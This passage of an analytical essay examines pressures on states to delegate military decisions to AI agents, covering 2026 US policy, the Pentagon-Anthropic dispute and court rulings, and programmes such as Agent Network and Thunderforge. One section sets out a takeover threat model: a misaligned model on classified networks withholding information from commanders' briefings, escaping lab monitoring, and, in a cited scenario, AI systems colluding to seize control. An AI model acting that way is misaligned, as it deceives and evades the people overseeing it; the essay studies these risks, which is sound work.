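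Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* puts the fear of falling behind more strongly. It warns of entering "a machine-speed fight with a dial-up mindset" and asserts that the Chinese military is already integrating AI into command and targeting. Its proposals are more cautious. The company wants doctrine to set three levels of authority for AI (advise, recommend and orchestrate) according to the task and what could go wrong. Planning, logistics and intelligence work could take more machine support sooner, while lethal or escalatory actions would need more human judgment. The company also recommends narrower tools with fallback modes wherever an enemy has degraded the networks, and expects the more capable agents to work at connected headquarters. So even a vendor with an interest in selling general agents does not expect them at the front for now.

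### When delegating pays

Some invented numbers show how the pressure works. A state that thinks only of its own interest delegates when

(gain in chance of winning × value of winning) > (chance of serious failure × loss it bears itself).

Suppose winning a war is worth 100 to a state, and letting a fast agent make decisions raises its chance of winning by ten percentage points. There is also a 2% chance that the agent fails badly, perhaps by attacking a neutral country, which would mean a loss of 300 for the state. The expected gain is 0.10 × 100 = 10 and the expected loss is 0.02 × 300 = 6, so the state delegates. If the chance of failure were 5%, the expected loss would be 15 and the state would keep people making the decisions. The expected gain and loss are equal when the chance of failure is about 3.3%.

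A bad failure also hurts other countries. Suppose the total harm is 1,000, including the state's own 300. At a 2% chance of failure, the expected harm to the world is 20, twice the 10 that the state hopes to gain, so delegating does more harm than good overall. The state still benefits because it bears only 6 of the 20. With these numbers, delegating makes the world worse off once the chance of failure passes 1%, but the state has no selfish reason to stop until 3.3%. This calculation still makes delegating look better than it is, because it counts the victory as a gain to the world and ignores the side that lost.

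A rival makes things worse. Imagine two equal states, each with a 50% chance of winning. If only one delegates, its chance rises to 60% and the other's falls to 40%. If both delegate, the advantages cancel and each is back at 50%. Suppose too that the remaining 700 of the damage from one state's failure falls entirely on the other. Each state's expected result is then:

| Who delegates | State A | State B |
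|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 |
| Only A | 54 | 26 |
| Both | 30 | 30 |

State B does better by delegating, whether or not A does. If A holds back, B can get 54 instead of 50, and if A delegates, B can get 30 instead of 26. The same is true of A. In this prisoner's dilemma, both states therefore delegate and end up with 30 each, although both would have had 50 if neither had delegated.

The two states could escape this competition through an agreement that each could verify, but there is little sign of one. Mother Jones reports that at talks in Geneva in November 2026, nearly 100 countries wanted quick, binding rules on autonomous weapons. The United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed, and the talks, which require consensus, were extended for two years. Even a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover planning agents that don't fire weapons.

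A real decision would be less orderly than this example. No tester could tell a minister whether a new agent's chance of serious failure was 2% or 5%, yet the choice depends on the difference. A state that estimated 2% when the true chance was 5% would delegate against its own interest. The value of winning also changes. If a government thinks it is fighting for survival and values victory at 300, the expected gain rises to 30 and the state delegates even at a 5% chance of failure. The pressure to delegate is therefore strongest on a state that is losing a war, and restraint in peacetime is a poor guide to what that state would do.

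### American policy in 2026

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy directing the Department of Defense to become an "AI-first" force and to field new frontier models within 30 days of their public release. The strategy's seven "Pace-Setting Projects" range from drone swarms to agents for battle management and office work. Hegseth also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. In terms of the worked example, he asserted that the expected gain exceeds the expected loss but gave no number for either.

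The Joint Staff approved a revised doctrine on choosing targets in April and did not announce it. Bloomberg saw the document and described it in an article that NDTV republished. The doctrine's new chapter on the future anticipates a shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", usually called a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. The chapter also makes nearly all of the competitive argument when it says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

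The doctrine is less certain elsewhere. It warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas, and notes in an appendix that automation does not replace human thinking. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the Department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That statement is consistent with the chapter, since the official was describing current practice and the chapter is about what may come. The chapter matters mainly as a sign that the officers who write doctrine now think a rival could force them to adopt full autonomy.

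At a Senate hearing in May, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating". The Cipher Brief reports that he cited what adversaries could now do and what the Pentagon had learned in the war with Iran. His examples were machines that hunt for mines in the Strait of Hormuz and a space-based interceptor that would have to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. Both are strong cases for letting machines act quickly without constant human control, but neither requires a general agent.

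NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, ordered the update. In it, the White House accuses competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties" and promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage". The memorandum requires the AI that agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllable means that people can monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. The new directive must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command", and the Department must review the directive every year.

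Commentators have read the memorandum in opposite ways. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from governance first to speed first, noting that it rescinds the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, groups it with an executive order on AI security and sees a more careful, custodial approach than the administration began with. The text supports both readings, because it sets deadlines of 90 or 120 days both for orders to buy faster and for orders to write testing methods and a risk strategy. The emphasis will depend on which offices carry out their orders.

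The new Directive 3000.09 was due around 3 September 2026. As of early December, the Department appears not to have publicly issued it, though it may have circulated a version internally, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Until a new text appears, the 2023 rules, with their senior reviews, are the only ones outsiders can examine.

Funding requests have moved faster than rules. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields large numbers of uncrewed systems, had $225 million in the 2026 budget year. The Cipher Brief quotes Senator Joni Ernst, who chaired the May hearing, as saying the Department was asking for $55 billion for 2027, more than two hundred times as much. Congress may not appropriate the full amount. By December, the special budget procedure behind part of the total $1.5 trillion defence request appeared to have reached a dead end, according to Defense Daily's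 *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

On 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the services. A memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's first operations and 7 January for sending the president a nominee to lead it (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that the president can create a command himself, as he did with Space Command in 2019, but that the budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. Defense Daily called congressional support tenuous. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate the powers he already has, which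 gives officials a way to proceed without new legislation.

### Drones and the software that directs them

Nearly all of this money and reorganisation is for drones. The new command's approved mission, which Vincent quotes, is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", meaning that the enemy should spend more on defending than the United States spends on attacking. According to National Law Review, the Army's follow-up plan covers autonomous artillery, combat vehicles, supply boats, mine-breaching equipment and reconnaissance. An autonomous supply boat may steer without approval for each turn, but it does one kind of work and has no representation of who oversees it. Of the four tests, most of these machines would score high only on authority, and not on breadth, planning or awareness.

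Official language blurs the difference. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* quotes Hegseth as crediting "cheap compute, superintelligence, and advanced commercial manufacturing" for the spread of low-cost precision weapons. He spoke a day after the administration began using "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and the weapons he meant are mostly small drones with cameras and explosives. Scharre observes that the tens of thousands of drones on the front in Ukraine are mostly remote-controlled and hardly cooperate with each other. The Straits Times reports one estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties, so a drone war can be very deadly with little autonomy of any kind.

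General agents are more likely to appear in the software that directs drones than in the drones themselves. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the whole "kill chain" should count as a weapon system, including the programs that combine sensor data, select targets and decide when to strike. On that view, a general agent directing simple, narrow drones from a headquarters would be part of a weapon. Spending on large fleets of narrow drones adds to the demand for such an agent, because a few officers can't direct a thousand drones well.

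### What Chinese military writers say about control

The phrase "battlefield singularity" has its roots in the writing of Chen Hanghui, a scholar at a Chinese army command college. Around 2016 he wrote of a coming singularity on the battlefield, past which the human mind could no longer keep up with combat run by AI. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), made the idea known in English in 2017. The PLA has since made "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI runs through command, sensing and weapons, an official goal.

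China also has its own reason to automate command. For about a decade the PLA has criticised some of its commanders for "five incapables", meaning that they cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy forces or deal with the unexpected. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so few of its officers have learned these skills in combat. Chinese leaders who doubt their commanders may find a planning agent more attractive than American generals do.

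The same leadership is preoccupied with control. The Communist Party insists on its "absolute leadership" over the armed forces and places political officers throughout them to secure it. An agent that interpreted orders in its own way would be a problem for the party, however skilled it was. Official military commentary also still repeats the Maoist line that people, not weapons, decide wars. A 2024 review of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on military AI, by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that Chinese defence experts were worried about poor data, weak sensors and networks, inadequate testing, and whether commanders could trust the systems. American experts have similar worries, but often assume that the Chinese have fewer.

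China's position has been less clear. In 2018 its diplomats told the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons that China favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but their definition covered only weapons that cannot be stopped once started, so the ban would exclude almost any weapon with an off switch. China's position on nuclear weapons is clearer. In November 2024 President Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them.

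Published writing is limited evidence of what the PLA will buy, because journal articles may lag behind secret programmes and Chinese officers write under censorship. Even so, it does not support NSPM-11's simple picture of a competitor with little regard for human oversight. Many Chinese writers appear to want the speed AI offers but distrust the machines, and a similar mix appears in American targeting doctrine. If both sides feel this way, each may be preparing to delegate more than it would without the competition.

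### How large the advantage would be

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, expects real but modest gains for a state that gets artificial general intelligence (AGI) before its rivals. AGI here means AI at or above the human level across the board. Opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist would lose some of the time. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on a deception that quicker French and British generals might have noticed in time to cut off the attacking army. Weisiger argues that AGI might have found the same plan, but that the plan would still have been a gamble.

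He finds similar limits to speed. In Ukraine, each side answered the other's drones with jamming and with netting hung over roads. A system that gives one army a large advantage becomes the first thing its enemy tries to destroy, so its owner can only use it as fast as factories replace it. Nuclear weapons would still deter an attack on a major power's core interests. He also points out that many benefits of speed would arrive well before AGI. If a narrow program provides most of the speed, a state gains less by switching to a general agent. In the worked example, if the gain in the chance of winning fell from ten percentage points to five, the expected gain would fall to 5, below the expected loss of 6, and the state would not delegate.

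Weisiger's argument is more reassuring about wars between great powers than about other wars. He concedes that armies that use AI well would pull further ahead of those that don't, and a country fighting a much weaker neighbour might find that gain worth having. He also accepts that pursuing military AI could become destabilising if leaders believed exaggerated claims about it. Governments act on the advantage they expect, so if the real advantage is small, that would restrain them only if they knew it.

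Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, thinks militaries have been hearing exaggerated claims for some time. His *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) argues that defence contractors and the offices that buy from them both benefit from the prospect of China or Russia winning the AI race. It also argues that machines can observe and act but cannot supply judgment, meaning the goals, values and commitments that give a decision its purpose. Even if he is right about judgment, a commander could give an agent a goal that people chose and let it make every later decision, and the agent would not need values of its own to do harm. His point about who benefits seems stronger, and it applies to Scale AI and to the Pentagon offices whose budgets grow with the threat.

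Governments are also wary of their own AI systems. The Pentagon's new software rules treat all AI-written code as unverified until it passes the same or similar checks as human code, MeriTalk reports, though they also list faster work as a benefit of AI. Scharre told Rodriguez about VRYAN, a Soviet computer system of the 1980s that was supposed to predict an American surprise attack. KGB officers got credit for sending in reports, so they sent in bogus ones, and the system ran on bad data. Even with honest reporting, such a system is hard to trust because there are no examples of the event it is meant to predict. For the same reasons, Scharre expects militaries to be conservative about using AI to warn of surprise attacks. He also notes that AI takes up only about 1% of the American defence budget, and he prefers to describe the competition as one to adopt the technology well.

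This fear restrains a state most when the state itself would suffer from the failure, so it does little to protect the neutral country in the worked example. Takeover is unusual because the state that built the system would lose everything along with everyone else. If a government counted that loss as 10,000, a one-in-a-thousand chance of takeover would cancel an expected gain of 10. A government that believed there was even a small risk of takeover would therefore have a selfish reason to hold back, even when facing competition.

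The officials making these choices in 2026 have shown little sign of favoring restraint. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to slow the improvement of their models. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, replied that every technology carries risks and that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to MeriTalk.

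## The case that militaries buy general AI and supply its access to force

A third group doubts that officers' caution or rivals' pressure matters much, because private laboratories, rather than armed forces, train frontier models. These models can already plan and do many kinds of work when a military buys them, and the military then chooses which networks, data and weapons to connect them to. On this view, a ministry could complete a system capable of takeover without running a programme to build one.

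### Why armed forces buy

Cost is the obvious reason for militaries to buy general AI, though probably not the main one. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs was growing about 2.4-fold a year and would pass a billion dollars by 2027. The United States could pay that out of a requested defence budget of $1.5 trillion. But a developer also has to pay for all the failed experiments before the final run. A laboratory recovers that money from millions of customers, whereas a defence ministry would have no customer but itself.

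AI researchers are harder for a military to get than chips. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops at roughly $200,000 a year, and the leading laboratories pay experienced researchers several times that. Security vetting also takes time. The Department of Defense took 18 months to vet Anthropic for its Top Secret facility clearance, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in a lawsuit between the two.

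The strongest reason for militaries to buy general AI is the pace of commercial progress. A frontier model goes out of date within months, while a defence programme usually takes years. A military could meet the 30-day deadline in Hegseth's January strategy only by buying models. A ministry that trained its own would probably end up with a worse model than the commercial ones its staff could use at home.

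China's armed forces seem to face the same choice. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the PLA had built a chatbot for military intelligence by adapting Llama, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download. Meta's terms forbade military use, but the company had no practical way to stop people who already had a copy.

### What the contracts allow

OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to develop military prototypes of their best models, for work ranging from logistics to general "warfighting", according to Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. OpenAI and Anthropic each had a two-year deal worth up to $200 million. Noury (2026) reported in *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* that on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google,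 Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services for "lawful operational use". It later added Oracle, according to Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies*. The agreements cover classified networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which hold secret and still more sensitive information. Officials said the models would combine data and help with decisions in combat, but gave few details.

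Of the eight suppliers, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, provide most of the general capability. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mostly provide the computing on which other companies' models run. Nvidia and Reflection make open models, which customers can alter on their own machines, and Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) describes both companies as new to classified work. Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI also run on GenAI.mil, the Department's portal for its own staff, where Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini in August, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). A hidden fault in one of these models could show up in many commands at once.

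Hegseth's January strategy also told officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. Google's contract allows "any lawful government purpose", according to a report by The Information cited in The Telegraph India's *Pentagon signs deals with top AI firms for classified networks*. Such language replaces the supplier's limits with legal ones, and the law sets few limits on autonomous weapons. No treaty bans them, and Directive 3000.09 is the Department's own policy, so the Department could rewrite it to allow a use it now rules out without any change to the contract.

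Some contracts do contain limits. According to Newsmax, a person familiar with one of the May agreements told reporters that it calls for human oversight of missions in which the AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. OpenAI said in July that its contracts with the Department rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is unclear how these exclusions fit with permission for any lawful use, or who would decide that an automated decision was high-stakes. A model could also still draft a campaign plan or help break into a foreign network without violating any of OpenAI's three exclusions.

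### Safeguards that change for government customers

The best evidence about altered safeguards comes from the Anthropic lawsuit. The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: training meant to make it follow human intentions, software that detects harmful use as it happens and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers accept. Since March 2025 the Department has used a separate version called Claude Gov. Its monitoring software records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

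Claude Gov's usage policy was looser too. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It still forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not technically enforce the policy or see how the Department used the model.

The Department evidently also wanted fewer refusals from OpenAI. Through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, Biddle obtained a contract document with a clause calling for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the document is an early draft and that it rejected the clause before signing. But the records request covered only final contracts, and no document that the Department released bears the word "draft". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Outsiders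 can't determine whether the signed contract included the clause, but OpenAI itself says that the Department proposed it.

A model that seldom refuses, like WarClaw, is unlikely to stop a bad order, so a laboratory that removes refusals has to trust the customer's judgment. AI laws that bind the laboratory may not apply to the model once a ministry has altered it.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department

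In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic that it would have to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses" by the Department and its contractors to put Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. From December to March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

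Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would protect Americans less than it seemed to. He also said Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations, and he repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

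The Department's officials wanted no company to have a say over lawful operations. Hegseth told senators that this was like "Boeing giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at". The comparison understates his problem in one respect, because a language model, unlike an aircraft, may have a trained tendency to decline a mission. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Department would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, although Amodei assured the Department that the company had no objection.

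Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, makes a more moderate version of the Department's case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) says that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that a supplier which keeps control over lawful uses of mission-critical AI creates "operational uncertainty" for the military. This is a reasonable worry for anyone planning an operation around the software, and a good argument for choosing another supplier. Anthropic never disputed that the Department could do that.

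On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead force it to provide Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

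Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving agencies such as the Department six months to phase them out. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal designation, which lets the Department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, followed in early March. According to Noury, no American company had received one before. Michael justified it in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war.

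### What the courts decided

The Department had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company challenged the designations in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the first statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system.

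Lin's order treats the memo's central claim as mistaken. The government did not dispute that a deployed Claude model does not change, that Anthropic cannot access it or shut it down, or that the Department tests each new version before using it. Lin also pointed to government behaviour that did not fit a real fear of sabotage. On 4 March, after the formal determination, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Agencies were also discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model for finding weaknesses in software.

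The US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, however, ruled for the Department on 25 September, by two votes to one. The ruling concerned the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which refers to "any person" where the first statute says "adversary". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Department considered necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the test was its conduct rather than its motives.

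By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates. The majority also cited tasks the model had refused, although Anthropic had since fixed those problems. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought a company that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its limits is not a supply-chain risk under the Act, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

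Part of the majority's thinking would apply to any supplier. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models. If a general model's unpredictability makes it dangerous to military systems, replacing Claude with ChatGPT does not remove the danger.

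Both rulings were still in force in early December. The San Francisco injunction blocks the first designation, but the second designation still lets the Department remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who backed the request. The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant a rehearing because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

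The Department did not wait for the courts, and in September officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", which leaves open other uses. He said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development (quoted in Freedom Bunker 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*). Those limits are much broader than the two restrictions that Lin says Anthropic insisted on keeping. Michael may have meant older terms that the company had offered to drop.

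The dispute suggests that a supplier's terms only weakly limit takeover risk. When one laboratory held out, the Department found others within months. The dispute also covered only a narrow part of the problem, since Anthropic had already allowed its general model to support offensive cyber operations, and neither side argued that a general model should stay off classified networks.

### What military access would add

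To take power, an AI system needs goals that conflict with its operators' wishes and the means to act on them. Its goals come mostly from training at a laboratory, while a military may supply the means by connecting the model to weapons, cyber tools and command networks. If a laboratory unknowingly trained a misaligned model, a defence ministry that bought it would get the misalignment along with the useful abilities, and the danger would be about the same as if the ministry had trained the model itself.

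Access to a military headquarters may matter more than access to weapons. A headquarters passes orders to people whose job is to follow them. It also holds intelligence about the forces that would respond if an AI system got out of control, and it would help plan the response. A misaligned model that prepared the commander's briefings could delay that response by leaving out information.

Secrecy also helps such a system. When a model behaves strangely for many commercial customers, its laboratory has a chance to notice and withdraw it, but on a classified network the laboratory may see nothing. Anthropic cannot watch or switch off Claude once it is deployed there. That fact helped the company in San Francisco, but it also means that the people who know the model best cannot help catch a fault. That job falls to the Department, whose AI oversight office is short of staff.

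*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-writers published in 2025, shows how AI systems might gain access to force. In its darker ending, the United States and China fear each other and let AI systems run a huge military build-up, with new factories and robots. The systems then make a deal with each other and later kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. The story is speculation, and even in it the systems don't defeat humanity with the army's guns. Military competition contributes to the takeover in the story by persuading governments to let AI systems run the factories.

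The design of military networks counts against the access argument. The Department keeps its secret networks separate from the public internet and from each other. A plot by many copies of a model would need a channel between them, but a copy on one of these networks cannot simply send messages to copies elsewhere. The model also does not learn from one copy's experience unless someone trains a new version. The separation also cuts a classified copy off from banks, cloud companies and the public, which a system would need to survive without its operators.

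These barriers can fail, however. In 2008 a malicious program called agent.btz got into the US military's classified networks, reportedly from a flash drive that someone plugged into a laptop in the Middle East, and the Pentagon took more than a year to remove it. Commanders also want AI to link sensors, headquarters and weapons across all the services, which conflicts with keeping systems separate. And copies of one model may act alike without communicating, because they share the same training and can make the same mistakes.

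A stronger objection is that a capable system might not need the military to take over. Commercial copies of the same models write code for companies, handle payments and talk to huge numbers of people. A misaligned commercial copy could steal money or break into data centres, and it would have far more ways to act than a copy on a sealed military network.

How much military access adds depends on how capable the system is. To illustrate with invented numbers, access might raise a weak misaligned system's chance of taking power from 0.01% to 0.02%, and a very strong system's chance from 90% to slightly more. It might raise the chance from 5% to 25% for a system in between, which could use an army well but could not yet build one. The argument is strongest for a period in which models are good enough for governments to rely on but still too weak to take over from an ordinary data centre. Nobody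 knows how long that period would last or whether it has begun.

### If a government ran the project itself

When a military buys AI, one institution trains the model and another controls the use of force. A government that trained its own frontier model would do both. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, proposed something close to this in November 2024, when it recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. It said such AI would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

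The commission's proposals were milder than the name suggested. It wanted multi-year government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating from the defence secretary for AI supplies, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders ahead of others. Private companies would probably still have trained the models. Critics objected that the commission had offered little evidence that China was running such a project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an American project would invite sabotage, because rivals would try to stop it rather than lose.

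A state project might lower some risks. A single builder without domestic competitors could slow down more easily, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that only a government could protect the most powerful models from foreign spies. But the officials checking the model would work in secret for the same government that wanted to use it, and a safety researcher who disagreed could not easily resign and tell the public why. The government would also face the pressure from rivals that leads states to delegate too much. On balance, a secret military project seems more dangerous than buying general AI, mainly because fewer outsiders could notice a mistake.

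Congress has so far ordered planning. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 told the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, with the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as its co-chairs. The statute gives the committee these main duties:

- write policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including AGI, and for reducing its risks
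- forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI, among them frontier models and agents
- assess how far adversaries have got
- study what would happen if the Department put such systems into its networks and operations
- draw up a strategy for adopting and overseeing them, with ways for people to keep control

The committee's report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027. None of its duties involves training a model. Its work assumes that very general AI may arrive and that the Department will want to use it, which fits the view of the military as a buyer. The work also gives senior officers a formal reason to think about control before they connect such AI to military systems, though the committee can only make recommendations.

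No public record shows that the United States has a government project to train a frontier general model. The closest is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and compared in urgency to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy runs it, working with private companies to train models and build agents for scientific research. China's government funds AI institutes that say they are pursuing general intelligence, but companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba make the country's leading models.

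A secret military project to build general AI remains possible. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people and stayed hidden from the public for years. A secret AI project would need tens of thousands of advanced chips from a handful of manufacturers and as much electricity as a town, so suppliers or people studying satellite images would have a good chance of noticing it. Secretly altering a bought model would be far easier, and the Department already has the models. It could also take more control without building anything, as Hegseth suggested when he threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. If a government compelled a laboratory to train a model to its specification, the government would count as the builder for this question, even if the engineers still worked for the company.

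## Whether the agents now being built for command and cyber work are general

Six American programmes have enough of a public record for outsiders to apply the four tests: breadth of tasks, planning over many steps, awareness of the system's own situation, and authority to act without approval. Three serve commanders and their staffs, and three do cyber work. China and Russia probably have similar projects, but they publish far less about what their armed forces buy. Even for the American programmes, the record consists mostly of press releases, speeches, requests to industry and one leak, so a score often depends on what an official chose to mention.

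### Agents for commanders and their staffs

Agent Network is the programme closest to decisions about whom to attack. The Department of Defense launched it on 25 June 2026 as one of the seven projects in Hegseth's January strategy. Its agents continuously scan intelligence feeds and operational systems and give commanders targeting options "within seconds", according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026). The Pentagon's AI office leads the project with the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. MeriTalk reports that Agent Network will start with military decision-making and predictive targeting, and that officials eventually want one common network of agents rather than separate ones built by each unit.

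Officials did not name the models at the launch. Defense One lists Palantir, which makes Maven, and Lumbra as key contractors. *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the project combines established frontier AI companies with newer suppliers. So general models probably do much of the reading and drafting.

The Department's press release states that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders make every decision. This clearly limits the agents' role in firing, but it limits their influence on decisions less. If the agents give a commander three options, the commander does not see the ones they discarded and cannot quickly find out why. The limit may also change. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* reports that the project, as described in the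 January strategy, extends from planning campaigns to carrying out the kill chain. The Department promised rigorous testing when it announced the network, so at least some testing had yet to be done.

Thunderforge is meant to help staffs write and revise war plans. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Defense Department, gave the contract to Scale AI in March 2025, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners and the Pacific and European commands as first users. Microsoft was to supply the large language models. Tadross and Jonker (2026), in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a post on Scale AI's website, say that a major operational plan takes two years to write and is often out of date by the time it is printed. They want agents to test each course of action overnight in thousands of physics-based simulations. A planner could, for example, test how a supply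 route would hold up if the enemy closed a port.

Tadross and Jonker wrote much of this in the future tense, and both work for the company selling the system. They also stress that it uses teams of specialised agents with different tools rather than one large model. That design does not make the system narrow, as Carlsmith's example of an automated chief executive showed. The people using Thunderforge would still choose the plan, but Tadross and Jonker expect commanders to move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop".

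Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, doubts that agents can do work this hard. According to Defense One, he argued in July 2025 that a language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token (a small piece of text), so it will make things up when a task needs more calculation than its tokens allow. But an agent can get round this limit by handing the calculation to another program. In Thunderforge, a simulator would work out how fuel runs down or how far a missile flies, and the model would only choose what to simulate and interpret the results. The simulation would not show whether its assumptions about the enemy are right, so a weak model could still produce a confident-sounding but useless plan.

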